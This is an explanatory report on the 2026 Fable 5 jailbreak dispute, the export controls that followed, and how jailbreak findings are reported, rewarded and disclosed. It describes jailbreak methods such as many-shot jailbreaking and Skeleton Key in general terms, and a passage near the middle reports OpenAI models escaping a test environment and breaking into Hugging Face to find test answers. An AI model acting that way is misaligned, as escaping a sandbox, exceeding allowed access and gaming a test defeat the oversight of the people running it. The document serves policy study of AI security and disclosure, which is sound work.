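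Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the paper, so her opinion was not fully independent, but her professional standing gave her good reason to describe it accurately. Other security experts agreed with her conclusion without having read the paper. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signers that evening, and SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported soon afterward that the total had passed 100. Many signers worked for companies that wanted to use such models, though their work also gave them practical knowledge of what the models could do.

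Stamos told Axios that only the restricted Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack. He said that Fable 5 could not search all of a large program such as the Linux kernel for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming it could.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker little or no added capability, but it does not show that the same technique could never have produced anything worse. Mowshowitz, who thought the government's case absurd, proposed a test to settle this. A tester would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then try the technique on Fable 5 without knowing where the flaw was. The government's case would have been stronger if the attempt succeeded. A failed attempt would have supported Anthropic much more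 strongly than a comparison on easy examples.

### Disputes that began before the launch

The administration had another reason to distrust Anthropic besides the jailbreak. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit their use for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had never applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

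Sacks and a White House official both said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether objective security concerns were behind the order. No document from the episode shows that the dispute caused the order, but the dispute helps explain why each side assumed the worst of the other.

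The administration had also clashed with Anthropic over access to Mythos, according to Washington Post findings summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic planned to add to Glasswing, but the company then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Officials believed that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Gizmodo noted that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, was also Amazon's executive chairman. The Post's account suited Amazon because it presented Amazon's warning as only the last of several reasons for the administration to act.

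WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access days before the export controls. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off access without any such threat.

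Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later established that the suspicion came from confusion with the earlier incident.

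According to Herrera and Nolan, the Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. If that is right, the government had considered this remedy before anyone jailbroke the model.

These older worries explain parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to organisations it trusted. The legal basis was the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models, and when the government relented, it let American organisations have Mythos 5 back first. This suggests that officials were worried about foreign access as well as safeguards. Amazon's warning probably determined when the government acted, while the earlier disputes made such a severe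 response more likely.

### Stories about Mythos before the order

News coverage could have influenced the decision less directly, by making officials fear the model months before Amazon called. *Behold Mythos!*, on DeepLearning.AI, wrote that the June launch came after "months of headlines" about a model with extraordinary abilities. The programmer Simon Willison thought the headlines had done harm. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a short post about Moussouris's article, Willison (2026) argued that decision-makers without technical training had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help secure software.

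The idea is plausible, because someone who has read repeatedly that a model is too dangerous to release will take a report of broken safeguards more seriously than someone hearing of the model for the first time. The coverage also seems to have emphasised what Mythos could do, such as writing an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, which is easier to remember than the difference between finding a flaw and carrying out an attack.

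But officials also had better sources than the press. Anthropic had worked with national security agencies on the release of Mythos, and the heads of the NSA and the CIA had expressed grave concern about what the latest models could do. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. These officials could have been just as alarmed without the press coverage. Much of that coverage also repeated Anthropic's own announcements, so any alarm it spread began with the company.

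No official cited a news story as a reason for the order. Coverage may have made senior politicians more receptive to Amazon's warning, but the only evidence for this is Willison's opinion and the order of events.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data, was among those due to meet the Commerce Department on Monday. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

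On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

A US official described the negotiations in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic had wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the company's first changes were not good enough, so it made more, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them. One source told Axios that the government had brought in far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally require. By mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, had told a House committee that the original order had gone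 through no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The main technical result was a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it was based on.

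The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but promised to reduce these mistakes over time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris had predicted roughly this kind of damage to defensive work, although it was milder than switching the model off.

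CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is known mainly secondhand. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official cited by Axios said that CAISI had rejected the first repairs. These statements could both be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap that the government wants closed. But if CAISI thought so highly of the original safeguards, its opinion gives little support to an order that removed the model from everyone.

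Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping to test them. It agreed to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on misuse before publication, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. According to DW, a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters listed Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks among the reasons for lifting the controls. The company also proposed a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks and announced a new programme for reporting them.

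Both sides could present this as a success. The government had obtained a fix and more control over future releases, and Anthropic had its product back without conceding that the jailbreak was dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, judged that the United States was now running a licensing system for leading models while denying it, and that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went. Kahn also thought the damage to customers' trust would last. Businesses in Europe and America had learned that they could lose a model overnight, and many were talking about open-weight alternatives, the most capable of which were Chinese.

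### Whether coverage helped to end them

The clearest trace of press coverage is in Congress. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with 12 questions about the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) cited "public reporting" suggesting that many leading models had overlapping abilities. The members asked whether the ability that worried the department was unique to one model, and whether it had tested every model against the same standard. Anthropic, Moussouris and the open letter had been making the same argument in the press all week.

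The letter shows that the reporting reached lawmakers and helped them ask better questions, but it is weak evidence that the reporting changed the outcome. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, but Anthropic had been negotiating for almost two weeks by then. In its account of the settlement, Axios credits technical changes and does not mention the letter. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

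The terms of the settlement also suggest that Moussouris's argument did not play a large role. She had said that the behaviour in Amazon's paper could not meaningfully be fixed and should not have worried anyone. If officials had agreed, they could have lifted the controls without asking for a repair. Instead, they insisted on a classifier that blocked the behaviour, and they rejected the first attempt.

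Publicity may have made the dispute harder to settle, because a technical argument that persuaded reporters and security specialists could look to the White House like a political attack. According to *They screwed us*, officials resented that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report in a blog post and then enlisted an expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". Axios did not name the expert, but the description of events fits Moussouris. Matters got worse when Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official whom Trump had fired, praised her.

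Coverage could still have added pressure that left no record. Allied governments complained about losing access, and French and British politicians used the shutdown to argue for building their own AI. Customers and security firms told reporters that the order was hurting them. All of this made a long shutdown harder for the administration to sustain. But the governments and companies could complain to Washington directly, and Sacks had said on the second day that the administration wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. The reporting probably affected public opinion of the order more than its duration.

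### The OpenAI incident and later policy

Lawmakers reacted very differently to the next big AI security story, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had itself lowered their guardrails for the test, as *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) explained, and nobody had jailbroken them.

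The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build in ways to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu had also signed the June letter that questioned the export controls. A person can consistently want the government to have a clear legal power to stop a model and object when it improvises one.

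The speed of the announcement suggests that the incident influenced its timing, though Lieu and Moran probably had the idea earlier, since they could hardly have written the whole bill in a day. As with Fable 5, the facts came from companies, not from reporters' own investigations. But this time the companies disclosed them publicly, and the most dramatic interpretation was that a machine had escaped. Representative Greg Casar called the incident "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory independent testing.

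Klonick argued that this interpretation led lawmakers to the wrong remedy. A kill switch addresses the danger of a model too powerful to control. OpenAI had presented the story that way, which also flattered its product. Klonick thought the actual failure was that a company had turned off safeguards and built a poor test environment, and that incident reporting, outside audits and legal liability would address this better than a kill switch. The bill did include incident reporting, so the criticism applies to only part of it.

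The administration's plans for testing models predate both events, since the executive order of 2 June came first. In early August leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government reviews. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration kept the text private. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), linked the framework to the June order.

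On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is unclear whether the accord or any of the proposals cites the Fable episode. The proposals address one complaint the episode provoked, that the government had stopped a model without a law written for the purpose, but by then the OpenAI incident had given lawmakers another reason to want such a law.

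## Who may report a jailbreak and who may publish it, 2024 to 2026

Amazon could take its finding about Fable 5 straight to Anthropic, and its chief executive could raise it with the White House. Most people who find a jailbreak know nobody at the company. Since 2024 they have argued with AI companies over whether they can be sued or banned for testing a model, and whether they may publish what they find. They have gained little legal protection. In 2026 Anthropic opened a channel that lets people publish what they report, but it covers only jailbreaks about hacking.

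### Companies publish attacks on their own models

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits the large amount of text newer models can take in at once. The technique worked on Anthropic's models and on those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic said it wanted a fix as soon as possible and thought the method was simple enough for others to discover soon. It also thought current models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so researchers should work on the problem before more dangerous models arrived. The company had already briefed academics and competitors in confidence, and one of its defences had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

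The coverage was fairly favorable to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers detail how ‘many-shot jailbreaking’ can manipulate AI responses* (2024) appeared the same day and said the company had discovered a weakness in current models generally. Even the OECD's database of AI incidents credited Anthropic with the discovery, in an entry titled *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024). If an outsider had published the same attack, the headlines would probably have been about Anthropic's failure.

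In June, Microsoft disclosed an attack it called Skeleton Key. According to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*, the attack worked on all the models the company tested in April and May, which came from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft said it had shared the finding with other providers because the attack affected several companies' models. It had also blocked the attack on the models it managed, using a filtering product called Prompt Shields.

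The headlines were livelier this time. TweakTown's *Microsoft confirms existence of 'Skeleton Key' jailbreaking AI to make it evil* made Microsoft's announcement of its own research sound like an admission. DailyAI noted that the research was partly an opportunity to market Microsoft's safety products. It also called Skeleton Key a simple jailbreak and asked what hope there was against more complex ones.

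Anthropic and Microsoft had both warned other developers and worked on defences before they published, so the news stories can't have caused those first responses. The stories may have reached smaller developers whom nobody had warned, but there is no record of how many acted.

### The request for a safe harbour

Outsiders who run the same tests take a legal risk that a company's own staff do not. Most AI companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher who breaks the terms could lose an account or be sued. On 5 March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other experts published an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. The Washington Post covered the letter the same day and stressed that company rules were hindering independent testing of products used by millions of people.

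Some researchers also sought an exemption from the US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it recommended against one for research into AI trustworthiness. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The office accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, did not come from that law. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

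The ruling does not seem to have attracted much general news coverage. It changed little for researchers, since even an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The next round of petitions was due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. That round will decide the exemption for security research from 2027 to 2030.

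In August 2024, five months after the open letter, Anthropic began inviting selected outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $15,000. Only the people it invited gained permission to attack its models. The following March, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a paper by 34 authors that again asked for protection, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described as legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection from punitive bans. The repeated request suggests the letter and its coverage had not persuaded companies to promise protection to researchers in general.

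In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io examined ten state bills on advanced AI in August 2026 and found that none had a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. The bills regulate developers, but one in Michigan could still affect researchers. It would require large developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", and a company might respond by blocking researchers whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

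### The choices open to a finder

Posting a jailbreak publicly is the quickest way to get attention, but anyone can use the jailbreak until the company blocks it. A public post can also get a fast response. Tangermann recalled in *One Key to Rule Them All* that in 2024 OpenAI shut down a "Godmode" jailbreak of ChatGPT within hours of a hacker announcing it.

A private warning gives the company time to fix the flaw, as it did for OpenAI with the training-data flaw in 2023, and the finder can still publish later. The warning achieves nothing if nobody at the company reads it. If the flaw affects several companies, the finder has to contact each of them.

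A bounty programme permits the testing and pays whoever finds a jailbreak. In return, the finder often signs a non-disclosure agreement and may never be able to discuss the jailbreak.

Academics can publish a paper and withhold the details, as the Italian team did with its poems, and still get public credit.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research organisation Transluce tells developers about universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses related to hacking or biology before it tells the public. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. To qualify for early warning, a flaw should also have a feasible technical fix. The Carnegie Mellon attacks of 2023, which had no general fix, show why this condition is sensible.

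### Anthropic's public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude protected by a new set of classifiers. To win, a person had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Before this, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version of the classifiers, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

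Anthropic therefore paid about $15 for each hour of testing, far less than experts usually cost. The publicity probably helped to attract so much cheap labour. Anthropic also showed that a company could announce a successful jailbreak of its own system without much apparent damage. It had presented the event as a test from the start, so the jailbreak looked like a useful result.

The challenge tested a demonstration system for a week, using questions Anthropic chose. It did not give people a permanent way to report jailbreaks of ordinary products. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 that May, it listed a bug bounty programme among its safeguards, along with classifiers and monitoring.

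### Which companies accept reports

The essay *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) gives the fullest public account of companies' terms. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

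| Company and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme, for people it accepts | Paid; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | Unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement; finder may publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme, for people it accepts | Paid; non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
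| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No stated terms for jailbreak reports |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None |

Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience with one company, but a report this serious deserved an answer.

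Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagreed, pointing out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but could not describe a jailbreak method.

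Even researchers with good contacts at AI companies have limited influence over how those companies respond to their reports. Gleave wrote that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure, including ones run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This seems to conflict with the strict terms described in the essay, but those terms apply to special bounties for weapons jailbreaks, and the survey probably looked mostly at general forms for security flaws. A researcher who found a way into customers' accounts might therefore be freer to talk about it than one who got a model to explain a nerve agent.

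Rewards have grown since. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would pay nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from general security programmes, so the increase may not help people who find them. A larger reward also doesn't by itself give anyone more freedom to publish.

### The case for secrecy

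The companies' best argument against publication is that attackers can use a published jailbreak until someone blocks it. It may stay useful even then, because people can adapt a blocked prompt, as they did with every version of DAN. If the jailbreak produces instructions for making weapons, the finder proves that it works by showing those instructions, and once they are public they remain dangerous even if the company fixes its model.

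Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would let companies keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers warn governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness. It is unclear whether the present agreements allow someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic to report the same one to OpenAI.

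Companies also have more self-interested reasons. They advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, and published jailbreaks can undercut those claims. Legal liability may matter too. The essay quotes legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". It also notes that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, though the company later withdrew its support. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about lawsuits, but it does not show that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of them.

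Anthropic sets a different standard when it finds flaws in other people's software. *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, from Bureau of AI, reports that in January 2027 the company will cut its usual disclosure deadline for serious flaws found by Claude from 90 days to 30. The policy does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Some difference is reasonable, because a software patch usually closes a flaw more completely than a filter stops a jailbreak. It is harder to see why someone who helped Anthropic fix a weapons jailbreak should need its consent years later even to mention that the jailbreak existed.

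Strict terms may also deter people from reporting jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its flaws, especially when payment was uncertain. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints, and one interested user said the agreement was "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign can still post their jailbreak on X, which secrecy is supposed to prevent. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

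### Why hacking reports got an open channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats hacking reports more openly than weapons reports because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the hacking programme on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its export controls, in the same post as its promises to officials. The programme covered only Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the government had objected to. As of August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still hoping other developers would do the same.

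But Anthropic had been paying for reports of weapons jailbreaks long before that crisis, and the hacking programme pays nothing. If money is a guide, Anthropic took weapons at least as seriously as hacking. Pressure therefore explains the programme's openness better than it explains which risks the company cares about.

A cautious company would also have reason to treat hacking and biology differently. A report about hacking often involves a software flaw that can be fixed, and the security profession has decades of experience in publishing such flaws safely. Anthropic drafted its new rules with software companies that were used to this practice. Biologists have no equivalent tradition of publishing instructions for a pathogen, because there is no equivalent of a software update that would make them safe to publish.

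Government pressure probably determined when the hacking programme opened and why it covered Fable 5, while the nature of the information made openness easier to accept. This is an inference from dates and terms, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why it treats hacking and weapons reports differently. The inference could be tested better if Anthropic opened a similar programme for weapons reports without a crisis, or if another company opened one for hacking. There is little reason to think that press coverage led to the new terms, since the officials had learned of the jailbreak privately.

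### What finders gain from publicity

People who find jailbreaks have some incentives to exaggerate them. A memorable name helps a jailbreak become news. Microsoft first presented Skeleton Key as Master Key. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, published an advisory about a jailbreak that its finder named "Inception". The jailbreak affected eight companies' products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the centre considered it and a second jailbreak "of low severity on their own". The Carnegie Mellon team created a website for its 2023 attacks, which made the work easy for reporters to find and quote.

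Security firms benefit most from publishing a jailbreak when the product is new. Security Boulevard's *AI jailbreak* page lists an August 2025 story headlined "It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5". Both firms sell protection for AI systems. 0DIN's post about its jailbreaks of Fable 5 took advantage of news coverage in much the same way. Further down, 0DIN reported that 130 of its jailbreaks had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, a fall of more than 90% in two generations. The post's title didn't mention this decline, which was good news for Anthropic.

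Publishing jailbreaks can win hobbyists a following. Pliny, who also posts as Pliny the Prompter, wrote in June 2024 of being "honored to be featured" by BBC News. A large audience can bring paid work and makes reporters more likely to notice the next finding, but these rewards don't mean that a popular hobbyist's findings are wrong.

Academics may gain citations from press coverage, though the best evidence comes from medicine. In 1991 David Phillips and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the journal's articles received 72.8% more citations in the following year if The New York Times had covered them than similar articles it had not covered. The coverage itself seems to have made the difference, rather than the newspaper's choice of better research, because the articles it selected for an edition it prepared but did not sell to the public during a 1978 strike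 received no such advantage. It is a reasonable inference that a jailbreak paper would benefit in the same way.

However, a 2023 study by Omer Akgul and colleagues found that people who look for software flaws in return for bounties were motivated most by money and the chance to learn, and that reputation was among their weakest motives. Unresponsive companies were among their biggest complaints. People may be reluctant to admit that they want fame, and those who care most about it may avoid bounties. Still, the study suggests that prompt replies and fair payment would discourage many finders from going to the press.

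Publicity can also serve the public. In a 2010 paper cited by Longpre and colleagues, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied software patches using records from CERT/CC and another database. They estimated that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the closest thing to a measurement of finders' frequent claim that companies act faster once a problem is public.

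The result does not apply directly to jailbreaks. Arora and colleagues studied the publication of technical details, which often happens without any press coverage. A quick fix for a jailbreak may also be superficial. Nobody seems to have compared repair times across a large set of jailbreaks with and without press coverage. Such a study would need the companies' private records, which the non-disclosure agreements cover.

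### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

People who find jailbreaks tend to overstate their severity, and companies tend to understate it, so a shared measure would be useful to officials and reporters. Anthropic proposed one after the Fable 5 dispute, which was largely about how severe a jailbreak was. It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. The scale applies only to hacking, and assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

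| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | One particular vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
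| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

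Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a grave new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon. This rule limits a company's ability to play down an embarrassing result after the calculation, but the company can still get a lower level by choosing low scores on the axes.

Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated level 0, because every security scanner can already detect it and the capability gain is zero.

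At the other extreme, Anthropic's example of a level 4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

The scale's baseline of existing tools includes other companies' models, so if one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's products are rated less severe. The ratings are a fair measure of what a particular jailbreak adds, but they would be a poor measure of the danger to the public, which would have grown while the ratings fell.

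The baseline would also have mattered in June. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did for Amazon, the finding would probably have scored level 0. An official who believed that the same technique could unlock more of Mythos's abilities would have scored it higher. The scale would have clarified the disagreement without settling it.

Discoverability is more directly connected to news coverage. A jailbreak that a trusted person keeps confidential gets the lowest score on this axis, and one that is already public gets the highest. A finder who posts a jailbreak, or a newspaper that prints the prompt, can therefore raise its rating without changing the jailbreak itself. This makes sense as a measure of risk, because more people can then use the attack, but it also gives companies a respectable reason to ask people not to publish.

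0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which predates Anthropic's scale, describes a weighted score from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, and flexibility across subjects and the danger of the answers for 30% each. A jailbreak that worked on every model tested but scored zero for flexibility and danger would still get 10 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 4. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would get 0, so two honest reports of the same finding could give readers very different impressions.

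Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed Anthropic's four axes but objected to companies owning the scale that rates their own products. It preferred an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and was already developing a score for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that OWASP project and so is not a neutral judge of who should do the work, but the companies have a clear conflict of interest.

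The article also warned against relying on a single number. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, does not measure whether criminals are using a flaw or whether the affected system is important. According to the article, research found that choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random, and the US government has since stopped using the score to set its repair deadlines. Scoring jailbreaks raises the same problem, because a technique that works on a shop's customer-service chatbot is far more dangerous on an AI system that can change a company's live software, and Anthropic's axes do not directly measure that difference.

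### FLARE-AI and proposals for a clearing house

A rating does not help someone who finds a flaw but has nowhere to report it, or too many places to choose from. Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI to 53 at MITRE, a research organisation that runs a database of attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models were likely to have the same flaw. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about some of the channels.

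On 1 July 2026 the group launched FLARE-AI, a free website that prepares one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a user must answer six questions and can answer up to 30. The site then suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should receive the report. It doesn't keep a copy, and the user decides who receives the report. The designers had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

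WIRED covered the launch the same day in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), which presented the site as a place for ordinary users to complain about a chatbot trying to build a bomb or leak their personal information. That description is more alarming than the designers' own, though the site does accept reports from anyone. Low awareness of flaw reporting was one of the problems the designers wanted to solve, and the story may have reached people who had never heard of it.

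FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It is connected to CERT/CC, whose experts review the reports they receive and, where justified, arrange repairs and disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw an official identifying number and publish a notice about it, so no single company controls what the public learns.

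The site can't make a company respond, and it gives no legal protection to the person who finds a flaw. Its designers acknowledged that safe harbours are still needed and that a central system for unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. The site reduces that risk by not storing the reports, but the organisations that receive them must still keep them safe.

The security industry has proposed a more private arrangement, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat were leading the draft. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. An alliance of more than 120 organisations would analyse the reports, warn those affected and recommend improvements. The exchange could spread warnings quickly among companies, but its confidentiality would make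 it less useful to an independent finder who wants to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the companies a limited time to fix the problem, and then help the finder publish and collect a reward. The companies would pay for the rewards, so the clearing house would need protection from their influence. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. Researchers could then compare the repair times for jailbreaks that newspapers covered and those they did not.
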